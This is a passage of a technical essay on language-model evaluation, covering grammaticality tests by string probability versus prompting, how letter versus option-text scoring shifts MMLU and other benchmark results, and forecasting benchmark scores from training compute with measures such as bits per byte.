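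Leivada and colleagues therefore judged the probabilities by the human standard. They argued that if probability reveals grammar, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They searched the probabilities published with the letter for the best cut-off, which classified 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. The models had scored almost the same, 59% and 56%, by answering questions. For 13 other models, the best cut-offs classified between 55% and 61% of sentences correctly, both on the 80 sentences and on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs.

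These numbers look damaging, but a model with excellent grammar would produce them too. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why with a simple model of how people write. A writer has a message *m* in mind and usually puts it into words correctly, but with a small probability ε makes an error. A grammatical sentence *s* and its faulty partner *s′* then have roughly these log-probabilities:

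log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

Here *c* is a constant that depends on how many different errors are possible and on how common similar messages are. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − c

The difference in probability within a pair depends on the error, while the probability of a single sentence depends mostly on how likely anyone is to say such a thing. Suppose one correct sentence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a rarer one has 10⁻²⁶, and an error makes either sentence 1,000 times less probable. The correct version is more probable in both pairs, but the faulty version of the common sentence, at 10⁻²³, is 1,000 times as probable as the correct version of the rare one. No single cut-off can therefore separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge"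 a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English tests, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They tried five ways of scoring sentences, including some that correct for sentence length and word frequency, so common words alone do not explain the overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

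The theory also explains why these models write almost nothing but grammatical text even though no probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After writing "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to choose between continuations such as "are" and "is". It makes a comparison much like a minimal pair at every step, so it doesn't need a cut-off for whole sentences.

### Grammar or word frequency?

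The failure of a cut-off is therefore no evidence against grammatical knowledge, though passing minimal pairs is not full proof of it either. Leivada and colleagues suggest that a model might favour well-formed sentences just because its training text contains more sentences like them. Futrell and Mahowald offer some support for this, reporting that a simple program that counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, though not as well as a neural language model. A high score on a loosely built set of pairs may therefore be weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

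A better test controls what the model reads during training. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where the verb always came right after its subject. The text was therefore equally consistent with a rule that verbs agree with their subject and a rule that they agree with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences where the two rules give different answers, the models preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table", as people do. They had never seen a sentence with that structure, so its frequency cannot explain the preference.

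Researchers have also changed models' internal activity directly. In the lecture *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell (2026) described work that located the pattern of activity that stands for a plural subject. Adding this pattern while a model runs changes the form of the verb it writes, and the same pattern works in other languages. A table of common word sequences would have no such pattern to adjust. Together, these results make a good case that the models learned at least some grammar, mainly for agreement and mainly in English.

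### Knowledge that a model cannot report

It is still unclear whether text-davinci-003 had learned the grammar that it did not show in its answers. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. For example, a tired person may say "the keys is" and still know the rule for agreement. Hu and Levy propose the same distinction for models, in which sentence probabilities reflect competence and answers to prompts reflect performance.

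The linguist Roni Katzir rejects any such distinction. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long anyone waits, so its mistakes show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that a model's errors can be corrected by putting solved examples in the prompt or letting it write out some reasoning. This fairly answers Katzir's point about time, since writing out reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers, but it does not show that sentence probabilities are the right measure of competence.

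Hu and colleagues' stronger argument is a thought experiment about a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". The model could have learned all the same sentence structure and would still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Leivada and colleagues answer that people find these judgments extremely easy, so a test that doesn't require them of models hides a real difference. Both points can be right. Minimal pairs can show that a model has learned agreement, but Hu and colleagues also called the models' generalizations "human-like". That was too strong for the davinci models, because a person who has learned agreement can usually also spot the mistake when asked.

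Newer experiments suggest that answering questions about grammar and assigning probabilities to sentences draw on partly separate abilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight question prompts. The models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All of them beat chance with both methods. As Hu and Levy had found, questions understated the models' grammatical knowledge compared with sentence probability, but only for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Models with 70 billion or more scored higher on the questions.

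The two methods often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only about 0.25. For example, if each method got 90% of the pairs right, the two would agree on 82% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25. Each method would then get right about two thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong.

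Song and colleagues also tested whether a model uses its own probabilities when it answers. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model. Some of the models differed only in the random starting point of training, which made the comparison very strict. A model's answers predicted a near-identical model's probabilities as well as they predicted its own. The same was true for the simpler task of choosing the likelier next word. The answers carried real information about grammar, but the model apparently did not get that information from its own sentence probabilities. Song and colleagues say that larger closed models might behave differently.

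Sentence probabilities are the better evidence for a linguist who wants to know whether a network can learn agreement from text, but a writer who wants a proofreader has to judge a model by its answers to questions about grammar. The model text-davinci-003 would have been a very poor proofreader, since it accepted about five out of six faulty sentences as grammatical.

### When companies hide the probabilities

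Researchers can no longer run both tests on most commercial models. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. In 2023, OpenAI also stopped letting users look up the probability of tokens of their choice in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The 2024 letter also has minimal-pair results only for the davinci models, and only answers to questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Leivada and colleagues guess that OpenAI withdrew the probabilities because they reveal too much about its training data.

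A wrong answer is harder to interpret without probabilities. A model that answers "yes" to both sentences of a pair may not distinguish between them, or it may give "yes" a much higher probability for the grammatical one. Song and colleagues could tell these cases apart in open models by comparing the probabilities a model gave each answer for the two sentences. This comparison largely cancels out a general bias towards "yes".

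When a model's probabilities are not available, a tester can estimate some of them by repeated sampling. The tester can ask the model the same question a hundred times and count the answers, which gives a rough probability for "yes". This does not work for whole sentences. "Snails died the old", for example, has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁹, so it would turn up about once in 560 trillion samples.

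## How the scoring method changes MMLU results

Researchers have run MMLU, a 57-subject exam with four options per question, in many ways. The same model can score close to guessing or far above it, depending on whether the tester compares the probabilities of the option letters, compares those of the option texts, or reads the model's reply.

### The most probable letter and the written answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the option letter with the highest probability at the start of a model's reply matched the answer the model went on to write. They told six instruction-trained models to select one option and "only give a single letter", and generated the replies with greedy decoding. They fine-tuned a small language model to identify which option each reply chose.

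| Model | Letter and text disagree | Score by first token | Score by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two scoring methods gave different answers for Llama2-7b-Chat on more than half of the questions, but the scores are only 6.1 points apart. At most one of two differing answers can be right, so some disagreements raise one score, some raise the other, and many raise neither because both answers are wrong. Two methods could produce the same total while marking different questions correct, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the model got wrong.

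Some of the same researchers tested four models in a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*.

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Score by first token | Score by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma-7b is the most extreme case. Scored on its first token, it looks barely better than guessing, but its written answers are right half the time. The numbers that appear in both papers all match except the text score of Llama2-7b-Chat, which is 41.0% in one and 43.1% in the other, and neither paper explains why. The model's first-token score is the same in both, so the difference presumably comes from the written replies or from how the researchers marked them. This model refuses many questions, so the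 researchers may have treated refusals differently, but that is a guess.

### Replies that open with other words

A chat model may start its reply with "Sure!" before naming its option. Letter scoring still ranks the options by each letter's probability as the first token, even when "Sure" is more likely than any of them. Gemma-7b usually writes "Answer:" before its letter, and the Llama 2 models start with a space, so Wang and colleagues tried reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. Answers read this way were slightly more stable across prompt changes than first-token answers, but still less stable than the written ones.

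Refusals cause mismatches too. Llama2-7b-Chat refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, apparently because its safety training taught it to avoid the topic. Under letter scoring, each question still had a most probable letter, which counted as the model's answer. These questions are 6.4% of the 14,042 in the test set and would account for about an eighth of the model's mismatches.

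The problem also affects models newer than Llama 2. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked which token in the whole vocabulary was most likely to come first in a model's reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was an option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. The figure was 10.7% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B. Even when the most likely token is an option letter, it may not be the model's answer, since a reply may begin "A possible answer could be C".

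One remedy is for the tester to begin the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then compare the probabilities of the answer letters. With this opening, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was a letter 99.3% of the time, and its MMLU score rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Asking in the prompt for an answer from the list of options worked nearly as well for Gemma-2-9B (70.2%), but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%.

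The damage varies widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% without help even though its most probable first token was almost never a letter, so its ranking of the letters still carried most of the information. Gemma-2-9B's ranking carried very little. A tester can't tell which case applies without reading some replies.

### Preferred letters and the order of the options

A model may also favour a letter regardless of the question. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured this with a prompt that had no question and four options that all read "choice". They averaged the results over all 24 orderings of the four letters to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position in the list. All five models they tested favoured A.

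They then rearranged MMLU's options so that one chosen letter was never correct. A model with no bias toward any letter should score about the same whichever letter they choose.

| Model | Standard MMLU | A never correct | B never correct | C never correct | D never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
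| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-2 answered A nearly every time. Its score of 23.1% on the standard test equals the share of questions with A as the correct answer, averaged across subjects, so it reflects almost no knowledge. Mistral's score changed by 24 points even though the questions and the wording of the options stayed the same.

Moore and colleagues propose reporting the lowest of the four scores. This is a sensible correction for models that choose the same letter whenever they don't know the answer. A model that knows 30% of the answers and writes A for the rest would score 30%, but a model that guesses at random would still score 25%. The researchers also tried a prompt that names each letter in turn, measuring how probable the word "best" is after "answer choice A is the". The bias remained, and Mistral scored just 10.7% when A was never correct. All these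 tests used fairly small models and no solved examples in the prompt, and including the usual five examples might reduce the effect.

However, solved examples can introduce their own bias. Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-70b-Chat survey questions about public issues, preceded by a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". Under letter scoring, the model then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

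Shuffling the options gives each one a new letter and a new place in the list, so it brings out both kinds of preference at once. The follow-up study measured the effect with entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Entropy is calculated from the share of runs in which the model picked each option, identified by its content. It is 0 if the model always picks the same content, 1 if its picks are split evenly between two options and 2 if they are split evenly among all four. Under letter scoring, average entropy after shuffling was 1.04 for Llama2-7b-Chat, 0.96 for Llama2-13b-Chat, 0.87 for Gemma-7b and 0.52 for Mistral-7b. Shuffling the options changed the models' answers more than misspelling the question or swapping some of its words did.

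Letter-scored answers also changed when the researchers added three options: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know". In the worst case, a model changed its answer on nearly 70% of the questions, while Mistral-7b changed about a quarter of its answers.

### Linking a letter to its content

Letter scoring also depends on the model matching the right option to its letter, and even instruction-trained models sometimes get this wrong. When Wang and colleagues labelled 800 replies from Mistral-7b, they set aside 37 that contradicted themselves, for example by naming one letter and then describing a different letter's option. They set aside 16 of 800 for Llama2-7b-Chat.

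Many small base models can barely answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Gu and colleagues tested a base model called OLMo-1.7-7B on MMLU during its training. Its letter score stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its option-text score was already above chance by then, so the model had learned some of the knowledge before it could use the letters.

They also compared the two methods on 15 finished base models, with five solved examples in the prompt. These are some of the MMLU results:

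| Model | Letter scoring | Option-text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| OLMo-1.7-7B | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8% | 60.7% |

Letter scores alone make Pythia-6.7B appear to know almost nothing, while option-text scores alone badly underrate Llama3-70B. Option-text scoring lowers strong models' scores because they never see the options side by side, and many exam questions ask for the best of several statements. On the harder half of ARC, a school science benchmark, Llama3-70B got 6.3% of questions wrong when scored by letter and 31% wrong when scored by option text.

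OLMES, the testing standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, has testers score each model both by answer letter and by option text, then report the higher score. The weaker and mostly smaller models end up with their option-text score and the stronger ones with their letter score, but the rule doesn't depend on size. StableLM2-1.6B scores higher by letter, while Falcon-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters, scores higher by option text. The drawback is that one column of results can mix scores from two different tests, such as Falcon-7B's 42.1% by option text and Llama2-7B's 46.2% by letter. Gu and colleagues mark the letter scores so that readers can tell them apart.

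The two OLMo models are about the same size, but the newer one scores 26 points higher by letter and only 2 points higher by option text. Most of the 26-point gain is hard to explain by greater knowledge, and makes more sense if the newer model had mainly learned how to take the test.

### Training for the format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that many models have been trained on the kind of task that benchmarks use, which they call "training on the test task". From late 2023, developers began to report including instructions and question-and-answer text in the training of base models, such as OLMo 1.7 and StableLM 2. This is not cheating, as training on the test questions themselves would be, because people want models that can answer questions. But it makes scores hard to compare, because only some models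 were trained on the format.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models also tend to use more computing power in training, so they separated the two influences with this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *r* is the score from random guessing. Below a computing threshold *c*, a model only guesses, and above it, accuracy rises at a rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU.

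To correct for models' unequal practice with multiple-choice questions, researchers fine-tuned all 56 on the same set of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, making three passes through it, and then ran MMLU again. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained most, and some rose from chance to well above it. Pythia had looked far worse than Qwen 1.5, but after the fine-tuning, the two families improved with computing power in much the same way.

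Two further experiments make it less likely that fine-tuning hides a real difference in knowledge. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher, close to the lead of the newer models. Fine-tuning both groups in the same way reduced the gap to 0.6 points.

The other experiment changed the test and left the models alone. HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short passage, and the harder half of ARC usually use option-text scoring. Scored that way, newer and older models with equal computing power did about equally well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then recast both benchmarks in MMLU's format, listing and labelling all the options, and the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by option text shrank the newer models' lead from 6.8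 points to less than one. Leaked test questions are a poor explanation for these changes because the questions were the same in both formats. Fine-tuning on the practice questions also removed the newer models' leads on the reformatted ARC and HellaSwag.

This is strong evidence that much of the apparent progress on MMLU in that period came from familiarity with the format. Newer models may still know more than older ones, because the comparison holds computing power fixed and developers kept using more of it. Option-text scoring may also miss a real improvement in weighing options against each other. The fine-tuning also made the sudden rise in scores above chance appear in much smaller models.

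### Tasks that suit one format

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that models that have learned to link letters to content still don't do well on every benchmark when scored by letter, so that link is not the only obstacle. They scored 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families by both methods, without solved examples, and averaged the results.

| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Option-text scoring |
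|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC, harder half | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

The models that averaged 63.6% by letter on MMLU answered barely a third of HellaSwag questions correctly by letter. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because choosing the best ending for a passage is close to what a language model does in training, while listing the endings by letter turns the task into an unfamiliar exam format. Solved examples narrowed the gap but usually did not close it. In Gu and colleagues' tests with five examples, though, Llama3-70B scored 89.1% on HellaSwag by letter and 89.5% by option text, so the problem may fade in stronger models.

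Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the better format for each question, first using human rules about grammar and then using records of which format had worked for the model. Training on the human rules lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.9 points compared with using the better single format throughout. Training on the models' own results raised scores by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered them by 1.2 on MMLU.

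Those gains may be inflated. According to the paper, the classifier receives the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If this index marks the correct option, the classifier can exploit a model's bias toward one letter. Suppose a model always answers A when scored by letter on a two-option test, and gets 53% right when scored by option text. A classifier given the correct answers can choose letter scoring whenever A is correct and option-text scoring otherwise, for a total of about 76%. Something like this may have happened on WinoGrande, a two-option test of what a word in a sentence refers to. The smallest Qwen 3 model's score rose from about 53% to 81.2%, well above the 71.3% of a Qwen 3 model more than ten times its size. The averages in the table don't depend on the classifier, so this problem doesn't affect them.

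### Compressed models

The choice of scoring method can also reverse a conclusion about the effect of changing a model. Developers often compress small models to save memory, storing their numbers with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and then check whether the scores have dropped. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared the same two methods on four benchmarks other than MMLU, using eight instruction-trained models with fewer than two billion parameters, before and after compression.

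One of these is HaluEval, where a model must prefer a correct answer to a made-up one. This is how 4-bit compression changed the score of a model called SmolLM2-1.7B on the same 2,000 questions:

| Scoring method | Change after compression |
|---|---|
| Option text, average log-probability | +9.8 points |
| Option text, summed log-probability | +0.8 points |
| Letter, options in the published order | −13.6 points |
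| Letter, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

A researcher could report from this that compression helped the model, did nothing or did serious harm. Across 64 such comparisons, the changes measured by option text and by letter had a correlation of only 0.10. Some disagreement is inevitable because each measurement is noisy, so Abbas and colleagues worked out how high the correlation could have been. They split the questions into random halves many times and checked how well the changes on one half matched those on the other. This gave a reliability of 0.70 for option text and 0.84 for letters. If both methods measured the same thing, the highest correlation to expect would be

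√(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77

The result is far below that, so noise alone can't explain it.

Part of the explanation is that these models often choose by position. HaluEval lists the correct answer first, and the smallest SmolLM2 model scored 97.5% by letter in that order and 0.5% with the order reversed. By option text, it scored 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Compression to 4 bits made the models choose the first option more often in five cases and less often in the other three. But when Abbas and colleagues rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, the correlation rose only to 0.13, so something besides position must also make the two methods' results differ. Models this small are the most likely to struggle with letters, so the result may not carry over to large models.

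### When the model writes out its answer

Reading the whole reply prevents its opening words from being mistaken for the answer. A reply that starts with "Sure!" is scored by the option it goes on to name, and the "A" in "A possible answer could be C" no longer counts as a choice. The written answers also changed less when extra options were added, except in Mistral-7b, where the two methods were about equally stable.

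Models still favour certain letters and are still sensitive to option order when scored on their written answers, but less than when scored on letter probabilities. With shuffled options, the entropy of Llama2-7b-Chat's answers, which is lower when answers are more consistent, fell from 1.04 with letter scoring to 0.68 with text scoring. Gemma-7b's fell from 0.87 to 0.56. Mistral-7b's stayed at 0.52, probably because its first token already matched its text most of the time. For Gemma-7b and Llama2-7b-Chat, written answers were also less biased than letter probabilities corrected by subtracting an estimate of the model's letter bias. These figures come from open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and current models may be more consistent.

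A model that answers with only a letter has to link that letter to the right option. If it also writes out the option, a reader can see when the two don't match. Written responses also show refusals, and evaluators have to decide how to count them. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 99 of the 800 questions in the labelled sample.

Marking written replies also introduces errors. On the survey questions, a program that searched for an option letter followed by a full stop identified the chosen option in only 55% of replies, while Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier identified it in 99%. An inaccurate marking program could therefore distort results more than letter scoring does. And because the options are still in the prompt, a model still benefits from practice with the format and from any clues in the options.

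## Predicting test scores from model size and training compute

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers train small ones first and try to predict from them how the large one will do. They describe a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which they usually estimate as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads. A model with one billion parameters that reads 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

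It is fairly easy to forecast how well a model will predict ordinary text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p over a text the model did not train on, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. As compute grows, the loss tends to follow a simple curve:

L(C) = A / Cᵅ + E

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. Developers find A, α and E by fitting the curve to small training runs. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above E.

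Multiple-choice accuracy can stay at chance through several tenfold increases in compute and then climb quickly. Researchers have called such jumps emergent abilities. Training on the test task makes the climb start in smaller models, but part of the difficulty in predicting accuracy comes from how testers calculate the score.

### From log-probability to a mark

Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation for a single question through four quantities:

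log P(correct answer) → P(correct answer) → its share among the listed options → right or wrong

The first step undoes the logarithm. The second divides by the total probability of all listed options, and the third scores the question 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

The study tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. One family, Pythia, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the study also included checkpoints, copies saved partway through training. For each question, it used rank correlation to measure how consistently each of the four quantities rose with compute across a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always gave a higher value.

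On ARC Challenge, the harder half of the school science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log-probability of the correct answer. Using the probability itself gave the same result, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the answer options cut the figure to about 40%, and converting the resulting share into a score lowered it further. Much of the predictability is therefore lost before answers are marked right or wrong.

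This also limits how much a smoother score can help. The Brier score gives partial credit by adding up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal result, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It was about as hard to predict as the correct option's share because it is calculated from the same shares.

### Replacing Sydney with Hobart

In the invented example about the capital of Australia, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.35. Suppose the test had listed Hobart instead of Sydney, and the model had given Hobart 0.01.

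| | Sydney on the list | Hobart on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total for the four options | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Canberra's share | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Mark | Wrong | Right |

The model is the same in both columns and would still write "Sydney" under greedy decoding. The score changes only because the second list leaves out "Sydney", the one wrong answer that the model rates as more probable than the correct one.

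Anyone forecasting the mark therefore has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. Here is how they might change as the model grows, with invented numbers and only two options:

| Training compute | Canberra | Sydney | Log-probability of Canberra | Canberra's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.08 | 0.06 | −2.53 | 0.57 | Right |
| 10× | 0.15 | 0.20 | −1.90 | 0.43 | Wrong |
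| 100× | 0.30 | 0.35 | −1.20 | 0.46 | Wrong |
| 1,000× | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.67 | Right |

The log-probability of the correct answer rises at every step, while the model's answer goes from right to wrong and back. The model first learns that the answer is an Australian city, which raises the probability of Sydney as much as Canberra, and only later learns which city is the capital. Schaeffer and colleagues found that correct and incorrect options usually gain probability together, but that for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the incorrect ones could differ by many orders of magnitude.

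Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. If probability moves from one wrong answer, Perth, to another, Melbourne, the score on that question stays the same unless one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, Canberra, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. A forecaster would need a separate curve for every wrong option on every question, and it is unclear whether anyone can fit such curves well enough.

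### Smooth curves that look like jumps

Average accuracy may still be predictable even if single marks are not. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / Cᵅ

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Suppose A / Cᵅ starts at 6 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Accuracy on a four-option test would then rise from 25% to 29%, 42%, 60% and 77%. All five numbers come from one smooth formula, but on a graph they look like the scores of a model that guesses for a while and then suddenly learns.

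Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. The more common method, which first predicts the log-probability of the correct answer and then converts it to accuracy, was off by 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the conversion. They attribute the difference to errors building up over two fits.

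This is consistent with the results for single questions, because the average can rise smoothly if different questions flip from wrong to right at different model sizes. But the fits used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, and they became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differed by benchmark. A developer whose models all score near chance can't use the formula to predict when scores will start to rise.

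Free-response tests can produce apparent jumps as well. If an answer has ten tokens and must match the reference exactly, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. That rises to about 3% at a per-token probability of 0.7 and about 35% at 0.9.

### Bits per byte

Developers who need a usable score from small models can skip the later steps and work with the log-probability of the correct answer. They often convert it to bits per byte:

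bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / bytes in the answer

In plain English text, each letter is one byte. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, −log₂ 0.30 is 1.74 bits, and dividing by eight letters gives 0.22 bits per byte. A lower number means a better prediction. For a whole body of text, the same formula gives the number of bits per byte a compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a contest for very small models that uses this measure, starting from a baseline of 1.2244 bits per byte.

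Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies only partly comparable, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the V tokens in its vocabulary, so it needs log₂ V bits per token. *Parameter Golf* gives about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 and 3.7 for one of 8,192. Two untrained models with these vocabularies would score 10 / 2.4 = 4.2 and 13 / 3.7 = 3.5 bits per byte. The second starts with a better score because its vocabulary already contains common strings of letters. This difference does not arise when all the models compared use the same vocabulary, as in most experiments that compare training texts.

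### Choosing training data with small models

The measure is used mainly for those experiments, in which a developer trains one small model on each candidate collection of text, ranks the models, and hopes that large models would rank in the same order. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 collections. They counted how often a pair of collections ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with one-billion-parameter models. Random guessing would match half the time.

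| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 51.0% | 90.0% |

Part of the gain comes from lower noise. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the variation across one model's last few checkpoints, and switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH. But when they used small models to forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, bits per byte gave larger errors on some benchmarks. On SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

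The table's second column uses bits per byte for the large models too, so it shows only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It does not show whether bits per byte in small models predicts which large model will solve more problems, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the harder test on the same 25 collections, using the probability small models gave the correct answer to predict the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models. For MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, they could predict the order of more than 80% of the pairs with 0.01% of the large models' compute. Small models' accuracy had been nearly useless for predicting the programming results. Predictions for the two maths benchmarks stayed close to chance, and passed 80% only when the researchers also judged the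 large models by probability. The high maths figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about solving maths problems at this size, because one-billion-parameter models solve so few that their order by accuracy may be mostly noise.

Two other results from *DataDecide* affect how far to trust the measure. In small models, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the correct option alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much text on the subject a model was trained on. Once the small models had about a tenth of the large models' training compute, accuracy tended to become the better predictor.

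Developers now use such predictions to decide how to train models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute for AI trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of web pages, papers, code and other text. Models that small score near chance on multiple-choice questions and fail at maths and code, so the developers measured bits per byte on the correct answers instead. They fitted a formula for each task to predict the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks.

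Researchers do the same when they compare designs. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), models of up to one billion parameters all scored at chance on MMLU with lettered options and below 3% on maths and programming, so the main comparison uses bits per byte for those subjects. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise replaces near-random scores on GSM8K, HumanEval and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Its results for all training methods and model sizes fall on one curve when plotted against the loss on ordinary text. This is less surprising for the replaced scores, because both axes measure text prediction, but average accuracy on five other benchmarks also followed a single curve.

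### Completion tests from specialist text

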